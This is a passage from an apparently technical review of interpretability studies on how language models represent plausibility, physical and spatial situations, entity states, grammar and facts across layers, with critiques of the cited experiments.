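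The evidence that models use these directions is preliminary. The researchers added them to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Gemma normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events, its continuations included "new song" and "video game". But with the vector for inconceivable events, Llama still completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" and "club". On average, the continuations became less probable in the expected order, from the vector for improbable events to the one for inconceivable events. However, the researchers compared these results with unmodified models, and adding a large random vector might also produce unlikely text.

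### Where the judgment appears

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) examines which layers of Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, distinguish plausible sentences such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" from absurd ones such as "The baker near the school bakes sunlight". A probe did reliably better than chance only in layers 18 to 30. It did best at layer 22, where it would rate a random plausible sentence as more plausible than a random absurd one about 72% of the time. The probe used only one number per sentence, the average of all the sentence's activations at that layer, so it could easily have missed information in earlier layers.

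This late signal is compatible with the early effects in GPT-2, because Gupta and colleagues restored individual words, while the probe tested for a judgment about the whole sentence. A model could process "baker" and "sunlight" in early layers and detect the mismatch between them much later. Factual recall similarly involves an early site at the subject and a late site at the final token. Neither study identifies the components that combine the words.

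Experiments on larger models also suggest that late layers matter for plausibility judgments. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built a plausibility vector from the difference between a model's activations when it judged statements true and when it judged them false. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5 32B, adding or subtracting this vector in late layers reversed nearly all the model's judgments, while doing so in early layers reversed almost none.

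The plausibility vector could also change whether a model classified an argument as logically valid. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5 32B correctly classified every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, but only 61% of those with an implausible one. The vectors for plausibility and validity pointed in similar directions, and models in which they were more similar tended to confuse plausibility with validity more. Vectors for harmlessness and for category relations were much less similar to the validity vector, so the fact that both tasks involve a two-way choice does not fully explain the overlap.

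This is stronger causal evidence than the Phi-2 probe provides, but it concerns a narrower kind of plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues count a statement as plausible if it is true, and their statements are about categories, such as "Some dogs are canines". They also took the vectors from the position just before the answer, where a late-layer vector may encode a judgment the model has already computed.

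### Common-sense questions that depend on facts

Some questions that researchers classify as common sense depend heavily on factual recall. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studies Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B on questions such as whether Harry Potter can book a flight on Asiana Airlines. Gemma writes that Harry Potter is a fictional character and that fictional characters cannot book flights, then answers no.

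They describe three stages. First, when the model processes "Harry Potter", it adds related attributes, including "wizard" and "fictional". Second, when it writes its reasoning, attention heads retrieve several of these attributes and MLPs promote the one that fits the question. Third, attention carries the result to the conclusion. Removing the ten most important heads lowered the probability of the chosen attribute or the answer by 30 to 60%, while removing ten random heads lowered it by at most 2%. Removing just the MLP in layer 37 of Gemma's 42 layers lowered the chosen attribute's probability by 42%.

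Choosing the wrong attribute accounted for 74% of 167 failures by Gemma, and the right attribute was usually among the model's top five candidates. For example, when asked whether Persephone would be a good consultant to a landscape architect, Gemma retrieved her role as goddess of the underworld instead of vegetation.

The stages closely resemble those in the standard account of factual recall, but these questions mostly concern named people, places and things. On two other question sets, about everyday objects and social situations, Wang and colleagues found similar retrieval and conclusion stages but less enrichment of the subject. They suggest that those questions already contain much of the information the model needs.

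### Little causal work on current models

Very little causal research from 2026 examines everyday plausibility in current models. The nearest work concerns other kinds of knowledge, such as general rules. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to such rules in two Qwen models and LLaMA 3 8B. Formulas and descriptions of a rule depended most on earlier layers, while specific instances depended most on middle layers. If a statement's form has this much effect on which layers matter, the early peak for plausibility in GPT-2 may partly reflect the short true-or-false statements that Gupta and colleagues used.

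In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements, including contradictions, paradoxes and coherent controls. A probe was best at separating coherent statements from the rest at layer 18 of 34, where its balanced accuracy was 79% (chance is 50%). The model itself labelled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, although only 32 were. Lee did not intervene on the model, and proposes doing so next by changing the directions and features found in the study.

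## Do language models represent objects, space and physical change?

A language model can predict that a wine glass will usually break if it falls on a stone floor, even if the model represents little about the glass. It may have learned only that "glass", "fell" and "broke" tend to occur together. A richer explanation has three parts, each needing its own evidence: the model may encode properties of the object (glass is fragile), track what happens to the object in a text (the glass is now on the floor), and use either kind of information to predict what follows.

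A probe could find an object's weight in a vector even if the model never uses that information. A model could track which box a glass is in without encoding that glass breaks. Even a model that uses the object's weight, tracks the glass's location and encodes that glass breaks might not simulate how the glass falls.

### Size, weight and hardness

Many tests of physical properties use only a model's answers. *oLMpics* (2019) asked RoBERTa-L, a successor to BERT, whether one object is usually "larger" or "smaller" than another. The model's mistakes were mostly about objects of similar size, which suggests that it had learned something about size. But when an object was compared with the sun, the model mostly answered "larger", whatever the object was.

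Later tests covered more properties. *PROST* (2021) has 18,736 multiple-choice questions on ten concepts, including mass, height and whether an object can roll, bounce or break. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (2023) tests comparisons of mass, temperature and hardness. The objects in its mass pairs differ by more than a pound, enough for a person to notice. *NEWTON* (2023) found that models did well on some physical properties and poorly on others. The models tested are now old. Right answers also would not show how a model produced them, because it could answer many of the questions by recalling separate facts, such as that a leaf is light and a microwave is heavy.

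*Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) examined the vectors of BERT and an earlier model, ELMo. The vectors predicted an object's properties and what people can do with it well, but did not capture how the two are related, for example, that people can eat something because it is edible. A model of physics would have to connect properties, so this is a reason not to treat a list of readable properties as one.

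### Position and direction

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for spatial information inside Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used three kinds of text problem, each with four possible answers, and the models had to answer immediately. The table shows results for the chat version of Qwen in English. A probe score (R²) of 1 means the probe predicts the position or direction perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average.

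| Problem | Example | Accuracy | Best probe score | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | D is behind C, B is left of A... Where is E relative to A? | 49% | 0.37 | 19 |
| Direction | You are facing north. Turn right. Turn around. | 28% | About 0 | – |
| Coordinates | Start at (0, 0, 0). Move right by 2 units. | 62% | 0.40 | 20 |

Qwen therefore encodes some information about positions and coordinates, but the probes found none about direction. The model's answers about direction were close to chance and favoured common directions such as north. The score for coordinates partly reflects arithmetic ability, because many of the mistakes were calculation errors.

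An and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the layers where the probes did best. About 3 to 5% of the features responded selectively to spatial information, and only 12 to 18% of these overlapped between kinds of problem. The researchers conclude that the model has no unified representation of space. The low overlap is weak evidence for this, because they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of problem, and separately trained autoencoders can divide the same information into different features.

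They also tested whether the model uses the information. For the coordinate problems, they changed one instruction, such as "move left" to "move right", and patched activations from the changed prompt into the original run. This moved the answer towards the changed position, most strongly in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers. So activations in the middle layers affect the answer, but they may not represent a stored position, because they can also carry the changed instruction.

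Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on coordinates and 29% on direction, while removing other features had almost no effect. The direction result is hard to accept, because a model with 28% accuracy cannot lose 29 percentage points, and a relative drop of 29% would leave it below chance. Other figures conflict too, so the broad pattern is more credible than the exact layers. The paper also gives the best probe score for coordinates as about 0.25, at layer 16, and lists layer 31 as the best layer for the base version of Qwen, which has only 28 layers.

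Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, provide better evidence that models use positions. They asked whether one object is left or right of another, or above or below it, then swapped the two objects and asked again, which exposes models that guess. Two versions of the text model Vicuna scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but never got both questions in a pair right.

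The researchers then patched activations between the two versions of a scene in three other text models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using only pairs that the model answered correctly. Patching had the most effect at the words of the scene description in the early and middle layers. The effect moved to the object names in the question in the middle layers, and to the final token in the late layers. Patching the object names in the description restored the right answer in up to 73% of cases.

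To find out what these vectors encode, Song and colleagues subtracted each object's average vector, which removes most of what is specific to a red circle or a blue square. They then compared objects in different places:

Left–right direction = average vector of objects on the right − average vector of objects on the left

Adding differences of this kind to the vectors for the object names in the question changed the models' answers. Replacing the object names' vectors in the description with those from the swapped scene also shifted the vectors in the question along the same direction, and reversed the answer in 10 to 20% of cases, averaged over all layers. These models therefore encode where an object is, pass that information to the question and use it in the answer. But the scenes contain only two or three objects in simple layouts, and a label meaning roughly "on the left" would be enough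 to answer the questions, so the results do not show that the models represent distances or shapes.

Song and colleagues also studied versions of these models trained on images. Given the same written descriptions, these versions usually answered more accurately, and patching the object names restored the right answer in up to 95% of cases. Results from these image-trained versions cannot show what a model learns about space from text alone.

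### Objects that change during a text

The positions in these scenes never change. Li, Nye and Andreas (*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, 2021) tested whether models keep track of objects whose state changes. They fine-tuned BART and T5, two models that read a whole passage with one network (the encoder) before writing with another, on two sets of texts. The first set lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The second comes from a text game in which a player opens containers and picks things up.

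A linear probe was trained to predict each object's final state from the encoder's vectors. For beakers, it used only the vectors for the words that describe the initial contents. The table compares T5 with an untrained network and two simple guesses.

| Method | Beakers, each object | Beakers, whole situation | Game, each object | Game, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
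| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

T5's vectors contain information about changes that the simple guesses miss, though the advantage for individual beakers is modest. Most of this information comes from the original training. Even when T5 was not fine-tuned, the probe got 74.1% of beakers and 94.3% of game objects right.

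To test whether the models use this information, the researchers wrote two passages that begin with the same beakers. The first passage ends by emptying beaker 1, and the second by emptying beaker 2. They then replaced the encoder's vectors for the description of beaker 2 in the first passage with the corresponding vectors from the second. Neither passage describes both beakers as empty, but if the model uses this information, it should now behave as if they were. For example, it should not suggest pouring from either one.

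T5's next instruction fitted this combined situation 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original passages. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. This is causal evidence that both models track changes and use the result, at least for whether a beaker is empty. Li and colleagues caution that the situations are very simple and that even the best probe recovered the whole situation only about half the time.

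The result may not carry over to models such as GPT and Llama. The encoders of BART and T5 use words on both sides of each position, so the vectors at a beaker's first description can reflect a later instruction. GPT and Llama process text from left to right, so later words cannot affect those vectors. These models have to record the change in the beaker at a later position or compute it when producing the answer.

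### Finding what is in a box

Before a left-to-right model can follow changes, it has to connect each object with its place, which researchers call binding. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied binding in Llama 7B. Their prompt describes seven boxes whose contents never change, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the".

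They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups:

1. At the label "F" in the description, heads collect information about that part of the text.
2. When "F" appears again in the final sentence, other heads use this information to detect the position of the matching object.
3. At the final token, a third group brings in that position.
4. Later heads use the position to find "apple" and copy it to the output.

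With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit was right 66% of the time, the same as the full model. Chance is 14%. Patching showed that the middle groups of heads pass on the object's position rather than the word "apple". Patching in a position from a different prompt makes the model name the object at that position in the current prompt.

The same circuit works in versions of Llama fine-tuned on conversations or arithmetic. Arithmetic training raised the full model's accuracy to 82%, and the original 72 heads reached 72 to 73% in those versions. Copying the output of the last group of heads from an arithmetic-trained model into the original Llama raised its accuracy to that of the arithmetic-trained model. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

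Position is less reliable in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". In Gemma 2 2B, with lists of 20 groups of three linked words, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on two other signals. One identifies the answer's partner, so that "Ann" leads to whatever Ann loves. The other points directly to the answer word.

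To separate the signals, the researchers replaced the final token's vector with the one from another prompt, chosen so that each signal would lead to a different word. A simple model that combines all three signals reached 95% agreement with the language models' next-word probabilities. A single circuit for position therefore explains the models' behavior on short lists better than on long ones.

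### Following changes to the boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, added instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. They tested whether Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B build up a representation of all the boxes as they process the text.

Probes suggest that CodeLlama gathers information about a box only when asked about it, rather than keeping track of every box as it reads. At the final "the" of a question such as "Box 1 contains the", a probe identified whether an object mentioned in the text was in Box 1 with almost 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes that predicted which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%) and did no better at other token positions.

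The model also does not seem to apply the changes one at a time across layers, since the box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers than its final contents. Li, Guo and Andreas found that models fine-tuned on shuffles do combine changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the results differ because their instructions name each object, so a model can often find the answer without working through the sequence.

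The way the models handle removal shows a weakness of this method. In the early layers, CodeLlama marks the word for a removed object with a signal that makes it less likely as an answer. The signal that affects the output does not depend on the box, so the model treats "Remove the jar from Box 2" more like "Remove the jar from every box". This gives the right answer if there is only one jar and it is never put back in a box. Tang and colleagues predicted that the models would fail in other cases, and measured how often they wrongly left the object out.

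| Instruction | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when it is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the signal at the best layer in CodeLlama restored the missing object in 66%, 73% and 24% of these failures respectively. The last figure is low, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. The larger model handled that case almost perfectly, so it must have some way to override the signal.

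Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar delay when two boxes swap contents. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then swaps them. A model could update both boxes immediately, or it could keep the original pairs and, when asked about Box R, look back to where the text first mentioned the sock. In Gemma 2 9B, patching had a stronger effect just before the answer than at the end of the swap sentence, which supports the second possibility.

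With 38 of the model's 672 attention heads left intact and the others mean-ablated, accuracy was 89%, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads selects a location to attend to. When the researchers replaced its attention pattern with the one from a prompt whose answer was in a different location, the score of the object in that location rose by 6.79. In a control where the other prompt differed only in its objects, the score of that prompt's answer rose by just 0.26. The heads therefore pass on a location rather than the object. Oh and Demberg found similar small circuits in three other Gemma and Llama models, although the two families match boxes with objects somewhat differently.

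Tests with boxes are also artificial. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) uses natural stories instead, and reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities and that large models do so more accurately than people. Both people and models do worse as situations become more complex. This evidence is behavioural, so the models may use the same shortcuts in stories as they do with boxes.

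### Using a situation to interpret a pronoun

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar allows both readings, so a reader has to use knowledge about containers. Such puzzles, called Winograd schemas, test whether a model can use a situation that the text only implies.

In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) traced how changing one word in a sentence changes who the blank refers to. They used 200 pairs of sentences, such as "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful" and the same sentence with "available" in place of "successful". Their main model was the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that fills in blanks. It has 12 layers, numbered from 0, with the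 same 64 attention heads repeated in each. ALBERT got both versions right in 31.5% of pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. The main analysis covers pairs that ALBERT got right.

The researchers patched activations from one sentence of a pair into the other. They measured how far this shifted the odds between the right and wrong answers, as Finlayson and colleagues did for agreement. If the odds are 4 to 1 for the right name before patching and 2 to 1 for the wrong name afterwards, they have shifted by a factor of 8.

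Replacing the cue word's vector in the early layers switched the model's answer to the other name, but this effect began to fade around layer 9. Replacing the vector at the blank had an effect from layer 6, at other words from layer 7, and at the two names from layer 9. Swapping a cue word for a synonym had no significant effect, so a change of word alone does not explain the results.

Twenty-three of the 64 heads had a significant effect in at least one layer. The table shows five that together connect the cue word to the blank, and gives one layer where each had a clear effect.

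| Head | Layer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | Carries information from the cue word to other words |
| 8 | 10 | Does the same, including to the comma in some sentences |
| 45 | 8 | Brings the information to the two names |
| 53 | 11 | Brings the information to the two names |
| 60 | 11 | Makes the blank attend to one of the names |

Replacing what these heads read or write weakens the model's preference for the right name. Each head appears in every layer, so the stages overlap, with head 8 still reading the cue word after head 45 has begun to act on the names.

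For comparison, the researchers wrote versions in which grammar alone determines the answer. In "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", the plural verb means the blank must be "they". In these versions, information moved mostly directly from the verb to the blank, with much smaller effects at other words. ALBERT therefore seems to combine the cue word with more of the sentence when grammar doesn't determine the answer.

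A cue word might also favour one option by association, as "tasty" suggests a pie rather than a boat. Yamakoshi and colleagues checked for this by comparing the initial vectors of the cue word and the two options. The comparison solved only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right. Associations with longer phrases could still affect the results. Replacing one head at a time can also miss heads that do the same job as others.

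Some of the puzzles involve physical change. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until ___ was empty", the blank refers to the bottle, but if "full" replaces "empty", it refers to the cup. Other puzzles are social, such as whether Joe or the detective had received a report, and the averages combine both kinds. The experiments show that the cue word's effect passes through particular heads, but not that ALBERT represents water leaving one container and filling another. The effect of a learned link between "poured from" and "empty" could pass through the same heads. Yamakoshi and colleagues leave open whether the circuit is a genuine model of the situation.

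## Does other knowledge pass through the layers as facts do?

Most studies of language models examine one kind of knowledge, often in one model and with one style of prompt. If agreement depends on different layers in pythia-1b than facts do in GPT-2 XL, the difference could come from the kind of knowledge, the model or the prompts. A few studies avoid part of this problem by applying the same method to several kinds of knowledge in the same model.

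### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues looked for grammar in BERT using the same method that Dai and colleagues had used to find "knowledge neurons" for facts. In their main test, BERT has to choose between "those" and "that" in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the noun determines the answer. The researchers put each of 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those" into 1,000 sentences and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them.

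They found one neuron for plural and one for singular. The plural neuron appeared in every combination with "these" or "those", and the singular one in at least three quarters of those with "this" or "that". Neither appeared in combinations of the opposite number. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words outside the search, such as "two" and "several". The singular neuron had a weaker effect.

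Both neurons are near the top of BERT's 12 layers, where Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons for facts. Niu and colleagues therefore reject the idea that syntax is processed in lower layers than meaning, and suggest that the same mechanism may handle grammar and facts.

Their results for other models support this less. They measured how similar the neuron scores are across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. In BERT, the grammar tests scored 0.55 to 0.67, well within the range for facts (0.21 to 0.87). In GPT-2, they scored 0.15 to 0.24, lower than all 34 kinds of fact (0.27 to 0.76). In the larger LLaMA 2 7B, setting the neurons for subject-verb agreement to zero had less effect than in GPT-2.

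Even in BERT, the two neurons rarely determine the answer. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.8% on the most affected set of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three others. Editing knowledge neurons is also unreliable for facts. Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 2% and 48%, depending on the model and dataset.

### Tracing and editing grammar

Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For facts, Meng and colleagues had found an early site where MLPs matter most and a late site where attention does. Niu and colleagues did not find this division for agreement between a determiner and its noun. For subject-verb agreement, attention's effect peaked around layer 25 and the MLPs' effect at layers 30 to 35.

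For agreement, the MLPs' effect peaks after that of attention, whereas for facts it peaks before. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b also has attention first. But the contrast with facts is one of degree, since Niu and colleagues found that for facts the MLPs also have a second, weaker effect in late layers on average, and that some individual facts show no clear division.

Next, they used ROME to change what GPT-2 XL writes after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", so the change carried over to a new context. But it still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the taxi drivers".

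Edits to facts had similar limits. After an edit changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B, the edits succeeded 96 to 100% of the time, but the models did much worse when the researchers reversed the question or used a related word.

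### Do MLPs store only patterns of words?

Niu and colleagues conclude from these results that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns often resemble grammatical categories, but they also reflect which words tend to occur together. For example, setting BERT's plural neuron to zero made "scattered" less likely. English allows "scattered" before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but the word is more common before plural nouns.

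Word frequency and grammar are hard to separate this way, because the grammatical rule makes "these" common before plural nouns and rare before singular ones. Sentences with an attractor, such as "The guard near the doctors", are a better test because word frequency favors a plural verb after "doctors" while grammar requires a singular one. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b, which consists mostly of MLP neurons, controls the verb in such sentences even with new nouns. Its neurons therefore carry information more general than a link between particular words, though they need an attention head to move it.

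The edit to "the authors" is also weak evidence about the agreement rule. ROME ties a new output to one subject, and English has nouns such as "news" that look plural but take a singular verb. A model that had learned to treat "authors" as another exception should still write "the pilots are". The reversed question has a similar problem, because the edit changes what the model does at "Canada", but the new prompt begins with "Rome". Even without an edit, models trained on "A is B" statements often fail to infer "B is A".

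Niu and colleagues have good evidence that a few MLP neurons or one edited MLP layer cannot by themselves explain facts or grammar. The evidence that MLPs hold nothing more abstract than word patterns is much weaker. The disagreement is partly about what should count as knowledge, which these experiments cannot settle.

### Circuits for four types of knowledge

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), Yunzhi Yao, Ningyu Zhang and colleagues compared whole circuits for different types of knowledge. They removed connections between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Medium one at a time, leaving out those whose removal barely lowered the right answer's probability. They then ran the remaining circuit alone on new examples and counted how often the right answer was among its ten most likely next words. The table shows their average result for each type.

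| Type | What the model has to name | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Antonyms, first and last letters of words | 37% | 44% |
| Common sense | Categories of objects, colours inside fruit, workplaces | 56% | 25% |
| Factual | Capitals, countries of landmarks, languages | 21% | 47% |
| Bias | Associations with names and occupations | 62% | 66% |

Common sense seems to depend more on components outside the circuit, but one relation, the colour of the inside of a fruit, accounts for most of the difference. The full model scored 93% on it and the circuit 13%. On the other two common-sense relations, the full model averaged 37% and the circuit 31%.

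Several circuits did better than the full model. For the languages of countries, the circuit scored 75% and the model 16%. Yunzhi Yao and colleagues suggest that the model's other components add noise that hides the knowledge. But a circuit that behaves so differently from the model is a poor description of what the model does. Setting removed connections to zero may also have changed the results in ways unrelated to knowledge.

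The circuits generally included more components from the lower layers. The researchers also found that the right answer rises gradually through the early and middle layers, rather than appearing when late attention heads extract it. Given "The official language of France is", "French" became the top-ranked word at the final token after the MLP in layer 17 of 24.

In another experiment, they put worked examples in the prompt and removed the attention heads that joined the circuit only when the examples were present. This lowered performance on every type of knowledge they tried. The score fell from 62% to 33% for comparatives such as "smaller", from 79% to 53% for whether a substance is a solid, liquid or gas, and from 35% to 23% for people's occupations. Removing random heads had less effect. Heads that read the task from examples therefore seem to matter for very different kinds of knowledge,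 even if the model then retrieves the answers in different ways.

None of this compares facts with sentence grammar. The linguistic relations in the table are about the meaning and spelling of single words, and the comparatives are about word forms.

### Do grammar tasks share a circuit?

*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using a distinction from Mahowald and colleagues (2024). Formal competence is the ability to get the form of language right, and functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which includes reasoning and knowing facts. Many neuroscientists believe that the human brain has a network for formal competence that is separate from the regions it uses for functional competence. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five models with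 2 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

They chose five tasks of each type. The formal tasks are subject-verb agreement, matching "he" or "she" to a noun, choosing between "never" and "ever", naming a category ("Roses are a type of"), and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks are naming a country's capital, identifying which object is in a box, recalling an object's colour from a description, working out who received something, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

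For each task and model, they found the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of performance. They compared these circuits in two ways. The first is the share of connections that two circuits have in common:

Overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20 of them, the overlap is 20 / 180 = 0.11. The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, is how faithful one task's circuit is when it runs on another task. The table gives the medians.

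| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Formal tasks thus share only slightly more connections with each other than with functional tasks, which is evidence against a single grammar network. These overlaps are low but not accidental, since most artificial circuits of the same size overlapped with the real ones by less than 0.02. Even very similar tasks rarely overlap by more than 0.5. Naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital overlapped by 0.43, while three versions of the task about years and numbers overlapped by 0.25 to 0.31 in Llama 3 8B.

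Cross-task faithfulness separates formal tasks from functional ones better. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional ones. They got the same result when they built the circuits from whole components or from single dimensions of the components' outputs. They conclude that models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms, and that different combinations of these can handle the same task.

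The grouping is relative. A median of 0.11 means one formal task's circuit typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so it cannot really do the other task. The score also favors components that help with a task and can miss ones that work against the right answer. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b includes several neurons of the second kind.

The researchers rewrote the functional tasks without sentences to check whether they overlap with the formal tasks only because all the tasks use language. For instance, the task about years became "1842 < 18". The overlap remained low but above zero. Simple arithmetic in Llama 3 8B needed just 0.15% of the model's connections and also had little in common with other tasks, including the comparison of years.

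Much of what the circuits share is a "backbone" of MLPs. Every MLP in the model was part of every circuit, and 69% of the connections common to all circuits ran from one MLP to another, spanning the whole depth of the model. But an MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP. Leaving out the backbone at least halved the size of each circuit, yet the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

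### Is recall earlier than reasoning?

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports that early and middle layers support factual recall while deeper layers support reasoning. Disabling the components the paper associates with recall lowered performance by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling those it associates with reasoning lowered performance by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning.

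The evidence for this simple answer to the question of depth is weak. The abstract mentions three model families, but the paper describes experiments on only one model, the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B. There were 30 prompts of each type, so a 15% drop is only four or five answers. The paper's list of layers that consistently favoured one type also contradicts its main claim. The reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, and the recall layers include 17, 19 and 25.

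The recall and reasoning prompts differ in more than whether they require reasoning. A recall prompt asks for the capital of France. A matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so it is longer and contains the answer. Other reasoning prompts are puzzles that require the model to translate into an unfamiliar language. Fartale and colleagues found that 74% of the attention heads behaved differently on the two types of prompt, but these other differences could easily have caused that.

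### One fact, several sets of parameters

A model may not even use the same parts each time it recalls the same fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested models on the same facts in different formats, including open, multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank, true-or-false and two-step questions. If a model had one store of facts, it should be able to use a fact in every format it has mastered.

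They first followed two OLMo models through training. In about half of the cases they could test (47.9% for the 7B model and 50.3% for the 32B model), a model could use a fact in one format but not yet in another, even though it could already answer other questions in that second format.

They then searched four OLMo and Gemma models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that a model needs for one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, removing a set for countries' official languages lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. When they hid the country's name and restored only these components, the model recovered at least 69% of the accuracy it had lost.

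Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts separately for different tasks, at least in part. But they searched for components that affect one format and not the others, and those components might not store the facts themselves. A model could keep a shared store of facts and use different components to turn a fact into a letter for multiple choice or a word for an open question. Removing the components that produce one kind of answer would also affect only that format. The researchers acknowledge that components outside the sets they identified may contribute too.

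Gemma 2 9B seems to draw on more of these sets when it writes out its reasoning, which suggests that the sets for different formats can work together. Removing the set for the format in use lowered accuracy on the locations of landmarks by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging set from another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11 to 31% with reasoning.

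The study covers only facts, but it adds to the doubts about the early peak for plausibility in GPT-2 XL, because researchers used a different format for plausibility than for facts.

### Why depth is a weak basis for comparison

Comparing kinds of knowledge by layer number can mislead, because the numbers depend on many things besides the knowledge. Niu and colleagues, for example, searched for neurons in three models using the same test, in which the model must choose the noun form that goes with a word such as "that". The neurons they found were in the upper half of BERT, mostly in the first layer of GPT-2, and mostly in the last two of LLaMA 2's 32 layers.

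The depth at which a study finds knowledge also depends on the wording of the prompt and on the token position. A study that looks only at the final token, for instance, will tend to find the knowledge in late layers.

A peak also shows only where an intervention has its largest effect, and other layers may contribute too. The effects for two kinds of knowledge could therefore peak at the same layer even if the model uses different neurons for each, or at different layers even if it processes both in the same steps.

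Comparisons are more informative when researchers use the same model and method to test what a component passes on, which position it reads from, and whether it can do the same job in another task. Stolfo and colleagues' work on arithmetic comes closest to this, because they measured the same late MLPs in GPT-J on both sums and factual questions.

### The four tests applied

The table shows the results of the four tests for factual recall for each kind of knowledge. "Untested" means none of the studies described so far ran the test. The entries come from different models, so small differences in depth mean little.

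| Knowledge | Where is the effect, and how deep? | What do MLPs and attention do? | Enrichment, then extraction? | Do local edits generalise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Subject in early to middle layers, final token in late ones | MLPs dominate at the subject and attention at the final token, except in some Qwen models | Yes, though the last step also promotes irrelevant answers | Usually to rewordings, about half the time to consequences |
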